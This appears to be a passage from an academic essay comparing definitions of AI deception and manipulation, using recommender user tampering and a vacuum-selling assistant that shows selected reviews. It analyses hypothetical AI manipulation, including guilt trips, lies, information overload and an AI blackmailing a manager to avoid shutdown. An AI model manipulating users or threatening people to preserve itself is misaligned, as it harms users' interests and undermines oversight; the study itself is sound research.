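- recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward

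The designers want the system to use the upper route. The lower route may give it an incentive to change the user, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. They say that tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's interests. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations never changed anyone's interests.

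They tested this on five simulated users. In each session, the system recommended 30 articles from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other. Articles from the opposing side gradually raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 0.75. This was a simplified version of an effect reported in studies of social media.

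The trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring the left-wing users' politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, and then went back to left-wing ones. It used tampering on every user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. Suppose that seeing ten right-wing articles first raised the user's chance of clicking on each left-wing one to 0.75. On average, the ten right-wing articles would get 1 click and the next twenty left-wing articles would get 15, or 16 in total. If the articles couldn't change the user, the same sequence would get only 9 clicks, and the system would get more by recommending only left-wing articles.

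### Why an incentive isn't enough

A system can have an incentive to manipulate without manipulating anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a partly trained system may not have found the manipulative strategy that would increase its reward. A system can also act on an incentive to change people in ways that nobody minds. One of their examples is a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. It succeeds by changing what students believe about maths, as intended.

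The sales assistant has the same incentive whether or not it lies. If the battery is good and the assistant truthfully says so, its commission still depends on the message changing the customer's beliefs and leading to a purchase.

Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either. Carroll and colleagues imagine an untrained system with random parameters that, by chance, reliably and covertly changes what people believe about some topic and appears to reason about their mental states. It has no training objective, so it can't have an incentive to do this, but its behaviour still seems manipulative. They also point out that language models can learn manipulative tactics by imitating the people in their training data, which is a more realistic route to the same problem.

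In another case, which Carroll and colleagues call attempted manipulation, a system plans to influence people covertly in a way that can't succeed, because its model of people is wrong. The model includes a causal path through the person's mind that doesn't exist in the real graph.

Removing an incentive can still help. *MONA* describes a training method that gives an agent a control incentive over the current state and the rewards for the current step, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them. The method would remove the news recommender's incentive to polarize a user now to get clicks later, but not the incentive to use a guilt trip to sell a vacuum cleaner in one message.

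### Kenton's definition: benefit and a faulty response

A definition of manipulation therefore needs something besides the incentive. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, add conditions on how the influence works. They call a language agent's communication manipulative if

1. a person registers something from the agent, and
2. the person responds in a way that
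   - benefits the agent, and
   - results from bypassed rational deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure, meaning that the person faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

The three causes correspond to the three families of philosophical accounts. Kenton and colleagues join them with an "or", much as Rudinow did, so any one of the causes is enough for manipulation.

The benefit condition separates manipulation from error. Designers can't prevent every harmful mistake, but they can change what a system is rewarded for, so Kenton and colleagues want to identify behaviour that the system's objective encourages. Their definition doesn't require intent, which is difficult to attribute to an AI system. They also cite Marcia Baron's argument that even a human manipulator can be unaware of intending to manipulate.

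This account, developed for cases of deception, measures benefit by either the objective that developers trained the system on or an objective inferred from how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that the training objective is too narrow, and that inferring an objective brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI systems. Suppose a model trained only to predict text has learned guilt trips from its training data and uses one to sell a vacuum. The sale doesn't improve its predictions, so if benefit is measured by the training objective, the model doesn't benefit and the guilt trip isn't manipulative.

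The clause about faulty mental states makes every deception that gets someone to act in the deceiver's favour a case of manipulation, because a false belief is a faulty mental state. If the assistant lies about the battery and the customer buys the vacuum because she believes the lie, the assistant has manipulated her, however carefully she reasoned. The only deceptions that don't count as manipulation are those without this effect, such as a lie to a customer who had already decided to buy.

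Kenton and colleagues discuss deception separately and describe it only as similar to manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explicitly treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues do too, because manipulation needn't involve false beliefs. But that shows only that some manipulation isn't deception, not that all deception is manipulation. Anyone who agrees with Cohen that manipulation interferes with how a person's judgment works would have to restrict the clause to other faults, such as unwarranted fear or excessive guilt.

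The pressure clause similarly blurs the line between manipulation and coercion. Suppose an AI system threatens to publish a manager's private emails unless he keeps it running, and he gives in. He faces a cost from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, so the system has manipulated him under this definition. Most people would call this blackmail, and *Inter-Agent Influence* would class it as coercion, which it defines by the threat and imposition of costs. The clause could be limited to milder costs, such as a doctor's displeasure, but someone would have to decide how mild a cost must be to count.

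Kenton and colleagues themselves say it's unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives two examples of influence that bypasses conscious reasoning but usually isn't manipulative: people taking a credible source's word at face value, and people using mental shortcuts such as relying on whatever comes easily to mind. The same paper says that guilt-tripping someone into donating to charity bypasses deliberation, but this is debatable because a person can feel guilty and still weigh the guilt against the cost of donating.

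Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad. It covers a moving story, a plot twist, and a joke that briefly misleads people to set up the punchline, although they suggest that some of these might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They accept the breadth because, from a security point of view, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps the person. The definition is therefore reasonable for screening, where someone can review each flagged message, but less useful for deciding whether a particular message manipulated anyone.

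### Carroll's definition: covert influence

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentive:** whether changing people's behaviour would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.
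- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off than they would have been without it.

They then propose a definition based on the first three. A system manipulates if it behaves *as if* it had an incentive to change a person or another agent and were acting on that incentive intentionally and covertly.

The definition leaves out harm, because judging it requires a baseline that people can dispute. If a recommender makes someone's politics more extreme, the baseline could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Carroll and colleagues also want to be able to call some beneficial influence manipulative, such as some nudges.

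The words "as if" cover cases like the untrained system and a recommender that is only a lookup table, with a fixed output for each input. If the recommender happens to influence people covertly in many different situations, Carroll and colleagues call it manipulative, because we can model it as optimizing for engagement. If it influences one person in one situation and otherwise acts at random, they say it probably isn't manipulative. An objective that explained its behaviour would have to single out that situation, and would be about as complicated as the behaviour itself.

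Any behaviour maximizes an objective that scores it 1 and everything else 0, so without a restriction on which objectives count, "as if" would exclude nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only objectives that describe the system's behaviour compactly, but they don't say how compact the description must be. They also warn that an AI system might represent the world with concepts unlike ours, in which case its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind.

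Tarsney argues that the definition still faces most of the difficulties of attributing intentions. A system might consistently push people in one direction even though its behaviour as a whole doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives.

Covertness matters to Carroll and colleagues because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Their scheme has no category for open manipulation. They argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person explicitly did not assent and it succeeds anyway.

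But the guilt-tripped customer doesn't fit either description. She sees what the assistant is doing and resents it, so it isn't persuading her in this sense. It isn't obviously coercing her either. Carroll and colleagues use Allen Wood's account of coercion, on which the target is left with only one acceptable option. The customer arguably has a second, since she could go home without the vacuum and feel bad for an evening.

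Tarsney considers covertness inessential, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. Carroll's definition of covertness allows a partial reply, because under it covertness comes in degrees and concerns the *specific* ways in which a system tries to change someone. A viewer may know that an advertisement is meant to sell insurance without noticing that it works by making them anxious. This reply doesn't apply to the guilt trip, where the method is obvious.

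Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be mistaken about how an AI system works, and that asking them whether the system changed their behaviour may lead them to say yes.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives a legal analysis with similar parts, but replaces covertness with deniability. On this account, a manipulator intends to change someone's decision, has an incentive to do so, and thinks it can deny what it is doing. This could include some open guilt trips, since a salesman can say he was only asking about the customer's mother. But it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to think it could deny something.

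The published version of Carroll and colleagues' paper keeps the four axes but drops the proposed definition.

### Tarsney's definition: choices a person would endorse

Tarsney's definition depends on the effect of a statement, and leaves aside both how it works and why the speaker made it. It refers to what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions if she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or a choice, and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to reason well or reach the right answer. Tarsney then defines the two terms in parallel:

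- A statement is **deceptive** about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the beliefs she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is **manipulative** about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from the behaviour she would endorse in those conditions.

Endorsing something here means judging it appropriate for the person's *actual* situation. A customer who had already read every review would have no reason to read more, but she could still think that her less informed self should read some before buying.

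For beliefs, the distance can be a difference in probability. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the battery will last, and would settle on 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 40% or raises it to 80% is deceptive, because it moves her further from 60%. A statement that raises it to 65% is not deceptive, because it moves her closer. For choices, Tarsney considers what she would have done if the speaker had said nothing. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that, in semi-ideal conditions, she would consider worse than what she would have done otherwise.

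A causal model would need two interventions to represent this, one that removes the message and one that gives the customer the information and the time to think. Neither involves the sender's utility, so the definition requires no incentive, benefit or intent. Tarsney leaves these out because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

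He uses the person's own informed judgment as the standard, because a standard based on the facts could permit paternalism. If deception meant leading people away from what the evidence supports, a system would not be deceiving people when it concealed evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they kept believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

Tarsney's definitions separate deception from manipulation more clearly than Kenton's does. Suppose the lie about the battery gets a customer to buy a vacuum that she would have chosen on reflection anyway, because it is the only one light enough for her mother. Under Tarsney's definitions, the lie is deceptive about the battery but not manipulative, whereas under Kenton's it is manipulative if she bought the vacuum because she believed the lie.

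The open guilt trip can be manipulative without being deceptive. It is manipulative if the customers would tend to think, after informed reflection, that they should have kept their money, but not if they would tend to think that their mothers deserved the present, even though the words and the guilt are the same. This will seem wrong to anyone who objects to guilt trips because of how they work. Tarsney replies that the process isn't what matters. He sees no problem with people following a very trustworthy system's advice without deliberating, if they would endorse the results on informed reflection.

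Tarsney's definition also counts honest mistakes as manipulation. An assistant manipulates customers if it relies on an outdated review and talks them out of a vacuum that they would have been right to buy by their own standards. Tarsney is willing to accept results like this. He is proposing a stricter standard for AI systems than we apply to one another, and says it may have to cover behaviour we wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive or manipulative in a person.

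Private information creates a more serious problem. Suppose the shop's repair records show that the battery usually fails after about a year, but the public reviews all date from the first month after purchase and praise it. The records aren't public, so they aren't part of the customer's semi-ideal conditions, and a customer who read the reviews would be 90% confident that the battery will last. If the assistant's lie raises her confidence from 70% to 90%, it moves her towards the belief she would endorse under those conditions, so the definition doesn't count it as deceptive. Adding whatever information the speaker has to the semi-ideal conditions could fix this. An investigator would then have to find out what the assistant had access to, though that is easier than finding out what it believed.

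The definition also takes a lot of work to apply. Evaluators would have to find out what many people believe or choose on many topics at the start, after hearing from the system, and after informed reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Developers can also easily produce fine-tuned variants, each of which might mislead people in different ways. Tarsney concludes that direct testing isn't realistic at scale.

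He suggests automating it instead. Researchers could study how people's views change after sustained inquiry, perhaps once for each generation of AI systems, and use the findings to train a "defensive" system that flags misleading statements and supplies the missing context. The test would require far fewer resources, but its results would be predictions of what people would endorse, and someone would have to check their accuracy.

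### A definition in modal logic

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, give a fully formal definition of manipulation that doesn't use causal models. They say that a manipulator deliberately uses someone as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from them. ("BIAT" stands for "bring it about that".)

Write D_S for "S deliberately brings it about that", E_T for "T's actions bring it about that", and K_T for "T knows that". In the basic version, S manipulates T into making φ true if

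D_S(E_T φ ∧ ¬K_T D_S E_T φ)

This leaves out a technical clause for anything else S causes at the same time. In words, S deliberately causes T to make φ true without T knowing that S deliberately caused this. Other versions cover cases where S prevents T from doing something or gets T to act deliberately.

Like the causal definition of intention, the logic separates deliberate effects from side effects. It defines what follows from a given list of deliberate effects, but has no test for which effects belong on that list.

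Leturc and Bonnet's account also has trouble with open influence. It defines coercion by replacing concealment with knowledge: S deliberately gets T both to act deliberately and to know that S has done so. They describe coercion as pressure, but the formula includes no threat or cost. In their example of an online shop, a customer who buys a product knowing that the seller deliberately got them to buy it has been coerced. The formula could also apply to a customer who takes an honest recommendation from an assistant that is open about its commission, and to one who gives in to a guilt trip she can see. Both would then count as coerced, like someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint.

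## Misleading someone with true statements

Nothing in the selective sales talk about the vacuum cleaner was false. It is still deception under Carson's definition if the assistant meant the customer to conclude that the machine would last. Cohen thinks definitions like Carson's are too broad, because truths can mislead people in different ways, not all of which he regards as deception.

### Implicature, selection, framing and overload

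One way to mislead someone with a true statement is false implicature. Tarsney imagines a politician who says that some people may pay more tax under a new plan, knowing that everyone will. The statement is true, but listeners normally take "some" to mean "not all".

Selective evidence can mislead people even when every statement is true, because they treat the sample as typical. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a certain group, without claiming that the group is unusually criminal. Another is a car maker that advertises its safety award and doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organization.

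Framing means describing a fact in a way that favours a particular conclusion. In Cohen's example, one of two neighbouring shops puts up a sign announcing a 3% surcharge for paying by card. The other advertises the same difference as a discount for cash, and its owner correctly expects most people to conclude that this shop is cheaper. If a kettle costs $100 in cash and $103 by card in both shops, both signs are true but neither shop is cheaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate", though they may not form any false belief.

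Overload misleads people by giving them more information than they can take in. Cohen mentions doctors who, when asking for consent, disclose so much detail that the patient misunderstands the treatment. A speaker who does this on purpose can mislead someone without saying anything false or leaving anything out.

These cases differ in what it would take to correct the mistake. The shopper only has to work out what she would pay in each shop. The patient already has the facts but needs time, and perhaps some help. The voter and the viewer could think for longer and still be wrong, because they need a fact that nobody has given them. A causal model can represent this difference with two interventions, one that gives the person more time with the same message and one that adds the missing facts. The message misled the person through the way they processed it if more time is enough to correct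 the mistake, and through the evidence they had if only new facts would help.

Some cases fall between the two. The Delphic oracle told Croesus that if he went to war with the Persians he would destroy a great empire, and the empire turned out to be his own. Croesus took the prophecy in the most natural way, though more thought might have shown him that it was ambiguous.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen uses a similar contrast to narrow the definition of deception. His argument runs roughly as follows:

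1. Someone's judgment can arrive at a false belief because it received false content, or because something disturbed the way it works.
2. Deception supplies false content and leaves judgment working normally.
3. Manipulation that misleads disturbs the working of judgment, for instance by drawing attention away from what matters.
4. A true statement with no false implicature supplies no false content.
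5. So if such a statement produces a false belief, it must do so by disturbing judgment.
6. So someone who uses such a statement to mislead is manipulating and not deceiving.

The fourth step is narrower than it may look, because Cohen counts a false implicature as a falsehood, provided that competent hearers would normally take it from the statement in that context. The politician therefore deceives the voters, and Mary deceives John about Valentino. The discount sign and the excessive disclosure have no such implicature, so he classes them as manipulation. He says the same of influences that state nothing, such as the scent of pine in a house for sale.

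If this is right, the traditional definition is too broad, because intentionally causing a false belief isn't enough for deception. Cohen argues that, in ordinary speech, it sounds absurd to call someone a deceiver for telling the whole truth. Both shop owners gave the same information, so if one convinced customers of a falsehood, the other did too. He adds that if 95% of customers pay by card, the "discount" wording is the more natural way to describe the prices.

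The comparison between the shops is less decisive than it seems. The signs have the same content, but the traditional definition also depends on intention, and only one owner chose the wording because customers would draw a false conclusion from it. It may seem harsh to say this about a discount sign, but someone who defends the traditional definition can consistently say that only this owner deceives people, just as Steffi would have deceived Paul if she had meant him to think of the wrong Lewis.

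Overload is also harder to classify when the speaker uses it to hide something. Suppose the customer asks whether the vacuum cleaner has any problems, and the assistant sends her the complete forty-page repair log, expecting her to give up before she reaches the battery failures on page 31. She gives up and concludes that not much is wrong with the vacuum cleaner. Many people would probably call that deceptive, although every word of the log is true and it contains the answer to her question.

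The fifth step is the weakest, and one of Cohen's own examples counts against it. Someone goes through events so improbable that no reasonable person would believe an accurate account of them. If he gives the accurate account anyway, intending his listeners to conclude that the events never happened, he creates a false belief by telling the truth. Cohen says that most cases like this are manipulation without deception. But the listeners' judgment is working well, since it is reasonable to doubt such an improbable story. A true statement can therefore mislead people without interfering with their judgment.

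Cohen thinks the classification matters morally because we have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods, but at most a positive duty to make sure that other people reason well about what we tell them. Positive duties are usually weaker, and sometimes there is no duty at all. Nobody could warn customers about the possible effect of every colour, brand name and turn of phrase. This argument is convincing for a shopkeeper who happens to write "discount", but much less so for the assistant with the forty-page log, which causes a misunderstanding rather than just failing to prevent one. Cohen does allow that context can make a positive duty as strict as a negative one.

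### Krstić's objection

Vladimir Krstić has defended the traditional definition against this argument. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, maintains that a deceiver can use true signals, and refers back to a reply that he published in 2024. The reply concerns what he takes to be the strongest version of the case for narrowing the definition, which makes two claims:

- If an act compromises the victim's reasoning, it is manipulative but not deceptive.
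- If an act exposes the victim to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief, it is deceptive but not manipulative.

Krstić rejects this argument and keeps the view that intentionally causing a false belief is sufficient for deception. He adds that this view fits our most basic intuitions.

The two claims can't both hold without exceptions, because a single act can both give someone misleading evidence and compromise their reasoning. When the assistant falsely announced that a sale would end in sixty seconds, it gave the customer misleading evidence and made her panic. Taken literally, the claims imply that the announcement was both deceptive and not deceptive. A defender could apply the claims to each effect separately, so that the announcement deceived her about the deadline and manipulated her into paying without thinking. But then the same act is both deception and manipulation,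 so an act can compromise someone's reasoning and still be deceptive.

Cohen needs only the claim that a false belief doesn't result from deception when it results from disturbed judgment. This is narrower than the claim that deception and manipulation exclude each other. In a note in the 2018 paper, he says he prefers to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and by 2023 he was arguing that the two partly overlap. His best support for the narrower claim is the case in which someone implants a false belief by operating on the victim's brain. If that isn't deception, then deception requires more than intentionally causing a false belief.

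Mahon answers that the belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver brought about. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, also responds to Cohen with a definition based on evidence. Such a requirement would exclude the brain operation but not selective truths, since a biased sample is clearly misleading evidence. It is harder to say whether the word "discount" is evidence that a shop is cheap.

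In *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, Krstić and Saville (2019) criticize both halves of Cohen's distinction. They argue that a deceiver need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning when the victim is uncertain, and that some manipulators use the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty is a form of covert manipulation. Selective evidence is a good test of these claims because someone can use it to change how likely a person thinks something is without saying anything false.

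### Three good reviews

In this invented example, a shop has ten genuine reviews of each of its products. Half the products are good and half are bad. Each review is positive with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently of the others. An AI assistant shows the customer three positive reviews whenever the ten include at least three, and otherwise shows none. It earns 1 for each sale. The customer gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one, so she buys only if she thinks the product is more likely good than bad.

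A trusting customer takes the three reviews for a random sample. Three random reviews would all be positive with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 for a good product and 0.3³ = 0.027 for a bad one. The prior probabilities are equal and cancel out, so her probability that the product is good becomes

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) ≈ 0.95

A wary customer knows the assistant's rule. She realizes that the three reviews tell her only that at least three of the ten were positive. That happens with probability 0.9999 for a good product, but also with probability 0.617 for a bad one. Her probability becomes

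0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.617) ≈ 0.62

Both customers buy. Suppose the product is bad and has three positive reviews and seven negative ones, which is the most likely split for a bad product. Someone who had read all ten would put the chance that it was good at about 0.3%.

### What the causal-game definition leaves out

Under the causal-game definition, the assistant deceives both customers about whether the product is good. It intends the purchase because showing no reviews would earn it nothing, but would earn as much as its actual rule if the modeller guaranteed the same sales. The guarantee has to include sales of bad products, because for every hundred products the rule leads to about 50 sales of good ones and 31 of bad ones.

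Each customer also accepts that the product is good. She buys, as she would if she had observed that it was good, and she would have refused if she had observed that it was bad. The assistant doesn't accept that the product is good, since it would show the same reviews whatever it learned about the product's quality. All three conditions therefore hold. (For the wary customer this again stretches the word "belief", because she is only 62% confident.)

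The calculation would be the same if the assistant had made up all three reviews, so the definition can cover misleading truths without a special clause. But it also covers truths that hardly anyone would call misleading.

Suppose a second assistant picks three reviews at random and tells the customer so. For a bad product, all three will be positive by luck about 3% of the time. The customer will then be 95% confident that the product is good, which is what her evidence supports, and she will buy it. If this assistant aims to make sales and ignores quality, it meets all three conditions for deceiving her.

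A human seller who picked those reviews would probably come to think the product was good, and so wouldn't be a deceiver under Carson's definition. The second assistant counts as a deceiver only because its rule doesn't depend on the product's quality, which counts as a lack of belief under the acceptance test.

The repair that requires S's policy to change T's belief can separate the two assistants, but only with the right reference policy. If the reference policy is to show no reviews, both assistants change the customer's mind. If it is to show three random reviews, the selective assistant usually changes her mind, while the second assistant makes no difference because it already follows the reference policy. The trusting customer needs to see at least two positive reviews before she will buy, and with three positive reviews out of ten, a random draw would include that many only 18% of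 the time. So the modeller gets the right answer by deciding beforehand that an honest assistant would show a random sample, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Kenton's definition of deception

Kenton and colleagues give a definition that depends on what a message means. They adapt it from work by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki on animal communication. A signaller deceives a receiver if

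1. the receiver picks up something, Y, from the signaller (withholding a signal also counts),
2. the receiver responds in a way that
   - benefits the signaller, and
   - would make sense if Y meant X, and
3. X is false in this instance.

Like Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation, this one requires that the system benefit but does not require intention. A white lie that serves the system's objective is therefore deception, even if it also helps the person. They added the phrase about withholding, which Searcy and Nowicki left out because animals often signal to rivals or possible mates, who have no reason to expect cooperation. Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people, so they count withholding information as possible deception.

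Kenton and colleagues also considered a broader definition, which would make every unreliable signal deceptive. A signal is reliable if it is consistently correlated with something the receiver benefits from knowing. They left open what consistent correlation means, but mentioned one option, that the receiver does better on average by considering the signal than by ignoring it. They rejected the broader definition because it would make informative statements deceptive when they neither help nor harm anyone.

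By that standard, the selective assistant's reviews are reliable for both customers. Either customer gains 50 − 31 = 19 per hundred products by following them, and nothing on average by ignoring them. If a bad purchase cost three times as much, a customer would need to be more than 75% confident before buying. The wary customer would then stop buying, but the trusting one would continue and lose about 43 per hundred products. So the same display can be reliable for one person and harmful to another, depending on how well each understands it and how much a mistake would cost.

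Kenton's definition of deception concerns the particular case, here the bad product with three positive reviews. The first condition holds, and the purchase benefits the assistant. The rest depends on what the reviews mean:

| What the three reviews mean (X) | Is X true of the bad product? | Would buying be appropriate if X were true? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of the ten reviews are positive | Yes | Yes | No |
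| Three randomly chosen reviews are all positive | No | Yes | Yes |
| The product is good | No | Yes | Yes |

If the reviews mean whatever the customer takes them to mean, the assistant deceives the trusting customer, who takes them in the second way, but not the wary customer, who takes them in the first. If showing a positive review simply means that the product is good, the assistant deceives both.

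The usual source of an animal signal can help settle its meaning. Krstić describes female *Photuris* fireflies, which copy the flash of a female *Photinus* and eat the males that respond. Biologists and philosophers normally take the flash to mean that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate. A similar approach doesn't help much with the reviews, because the assistant shows three good reviews for nearly every good product but also for most of the bad ones. The reviews make it more likely that the product is good, but that is far from enough for them to mean that it is good.

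Krstić avoids the question of meaning by asking what a behaviour is for. On his current view, a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead someone. The deceiver need not intend this, and the signal need not be false. A behaviour's function is what natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. If training kept the three-review rule because trusting customers overestimated the products and bought them, the rule's function would be to mislead people, and the extra sales would be the result. An investigator would have to look at the assistant's training to find out, since a developer could have written the same rule to keep the page short.

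### Whether the customer could expect a fair sample

Under Cohen's account, showing a trusting customer the same three reviews can be deception or manipulation, depending on what she was entitled to assume. Suppose she asks the assistant what reviewers generally think of the product, and it replies with the three positive reviews. Any competent speaker would take them to be typical, so the answer falsely implies that they are. Her reasoning is sound, because 95% is the right conclusion to draw from three random positive reviews. The assistant has given her a false belief without disturbing her judgment, so it has deceived her but not manipulated her.

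Now suppose the same reviews appear in an advertisement under the heading "Some of our favourite reviews", and she is still 95% confident. Nobody has told her or implied that the reviews are typical. She has overlooked an obvious reason to discount them, and if the assistant relied on her doing so, it has manipulated her without deceiving her.

Cohen quotes Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. The seven negative reviews meet this condition when the customer asks what reviewers generally think, but probably not when she reads an advertisement. Cases such as an unlabelled panel of reviews beside the price fall in between, and customers may disagree about whether the shop owes them a fair sample.

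The wary customer is harder for Cohen to classify. She knows the rule, so the reviews don't mislead her about the sample, and she reasons correctly. The assistant seems to have neither deceived nor manipulated her, and she took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

But that answer is harder to accept in a slightly different case. Suppose the rule is to show six positive reviews when at least six of the ten are positive. Good products pass this test 97% of the time and bad ones only 5% of the time, so the wary customer can correctly be 95% confident that the product is good. Suppose a human salesman knows from the repair records that this particular product is bad, and shows her the six reviews to convince her that it is good.

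Carson's definition counts this as deception, and most people would surely agree. Yet the customer has no false belief about how the shop chose the reviews, and she is reasoning well. To count the salesman as a deceiver, Cohen would have to find a false implicature elsewhere, perhaps that the salesman knows of no serious fault. That implicature is plausible in a sales conversation, but it means that the false content may be about the speaker, while everything he has shown her about the product is genuine.

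Under Kenton's account of manipulation, if every false belief counts as a faulty mental state, the assistant manipulates the trusting customer whether or not she was entitled to assume a fair sample. If only faults in her reasoning count, it manipulates her only when she should have allowed for the selection. Under Carroll's proposed definition, only the influence on the trusting customer is covert, because the wary one knows how the assistant is influencing her.

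Tarsney's definitions depend on what each customer would think if she had seen all the public information. If the ten reviews are public, both customers' estimates would then be close to 0.3%. The display instead raises their estimates from 50% to 95% for one and 62% for the other, and leads both to buy something they would reject on reflection. The display is therefore both deceptive and manipulative for each of them.

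| | Trusting, entitled to assume a fair sample | Trusting, not entitled | Wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-game definition of deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| Kenton and colleagues on deception | Deception | Depends on what the reviews mean | Only if they mean the product is good |
| Cohen | Deception | Manipulation | Neither |
| Kenton and colleagues on manipulation, if only faulty reasoning counts | No | Manipulation | No |
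| Carroll and colleagues on manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | No |
| Tarsney | Both | Both | Both |

The causal-game definition and Tarsney's give the same result in every column, but for different reasons. How the assistant chose the reviews doesn't matter under the causal-game definition, while Tarsney's requires comparing the customer's conclusion with the one she would draw from all the reviews.

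What people are entitled to expect may also change as they rely more on AI systems. Tarsney points out that we tolerate selective advertising partly because we expect it and can adjust for it, and partly because people are roughly equally able to persuade one another. The wary customer could adjust only because she knew the rule and the number of reviews. If an assistant showed each customer the reviews most likely to persuade her, she could not adjust with a simple calculation. People may also expect more from an assistant they have asked for advice than from an advertisement.

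A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this, since each review is genuine. Evans and colleagues, whose 2021 proposal Tarsney discusses, suggest that users of a truthful AI system could protect themselves by asking it whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. If the trusting customer asked this about the bad product, the truthful answer would be yes. Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but insufficient. Readers of an advertisement usually can't ask it anything, and people who can ask may not think to. A capable system might also discourage the question or answer it with another misleading truth.

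## False beliefs produced by cues and by silence

A seller can mislead a customer without stating anything. Cohen's case against the traditional definition of deception begins with such examples.

### Pill and Scent

In the first example, Pill, a drug company knows that people associate blue more than orange with tranquillity, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. Buyers come to think the company's pills are stronger than a rival's orange pills, which contain the same drug, and buy more of the blue ones. In the second, Scent, a homeowner who wants more than the market price makes the house smell of fresh pine, and potential buyers overestimate its value. Both sellers intentionally cause a false belief, so both are deceivers under Carson's definition, but Cohen says that neither is.

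Cohen's reason is that a colour or a smell doesn't express a proposition, so it can't be true or false. Pills must have some colour, and no colour is more truthful than another. The house buyer saw and smelled the house as it was, and can keep it smelling of pine after moving in. The sellers disturbed people's judgment without conveying anything false, so on his account they manipulated people but didn't deceive them.

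Cohen contrasts these cases with one from Kant, in which someone packs a suitcase in plain view to make onlookers think he is leaving. The packer says nothing, but he knows that people commonly take packing to mean that a journey is coming. Cohen therefore treats the packing as a false proposition expressed without words, and the packer as a deceiver. Even if the pill also expresses a proposition, that it is blue, that proposition is true and isn't what the buyer wrongly believes.

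Cohen argues that the company isn't deceiving anyone even if it hides its reason for choosing blue. A speaker's state of mind matters, he says, when it concerns the truth of what they state, as when someone makes a claim without caring whether it is true. The company has stated nothing, and being truthful doesn't generally require explaining one's motives. He also argues that if Pill and Scent were deceptions, they couldn't be legitimate marketing. This is less convincing, because someone could reply that they are mild deceptions, which we tolerate in marketing.

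The suitcase may also differ from the pill because packing is evidence of a journey, while a pill's blue color is not evidence of its strength. People who pack usually travel, so the evidence exists whether or not anyone means to communicate by packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the packed bag as a natural sign, separately from conventional signs such as a wedding ring. Fallis uses evidence to distinguish deception from manipulation, and argues that Cohen's definition wrongly excludes clear cases of deception.

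Planted evidence seems to favour this approach. A burglar who leaves another man's glove at the scene deceives the police if they conclude that the other man was there. The trick works only if they don't suspect that anyone left the glove for them to find, so it is a stretch to say that the glove expresses a proposition. It is easier to say that the burglar gave them misleading evidence.

### Voices, tones and typing delays

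AI assistants also give people cues that aren't statements. One way to classify such a cue is to ask whether the person would give it as her reason for the false belief. Someone fooled by the suitcase would mention it, but someone who thinks the blue pill is stronger probably wouldn't mention its colour.

Suppose a shop's telephone assistant accurately describes a vacuum cleaner in a warm synthetic voice, and the caller comes away thinking the vacuum is better made than it is. This resembles Cohen's example of accurate information set to a jingle, in which the music makes listeners feel good about the product and the feeling produces unfounded beliefs about it. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception. The caller wouldn't give the warm voice as a reason for thinking the vacuum is well made.

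But the voice might also convince her that she is talking to a person. She would then give the voice as her reason, and a voice like that used to be good evidence of a human speaker. The same cue can therefore work like the blue pill for one belief and like the suitcase for another, so it makes little sense to classify a cue without saying which belief it produced.

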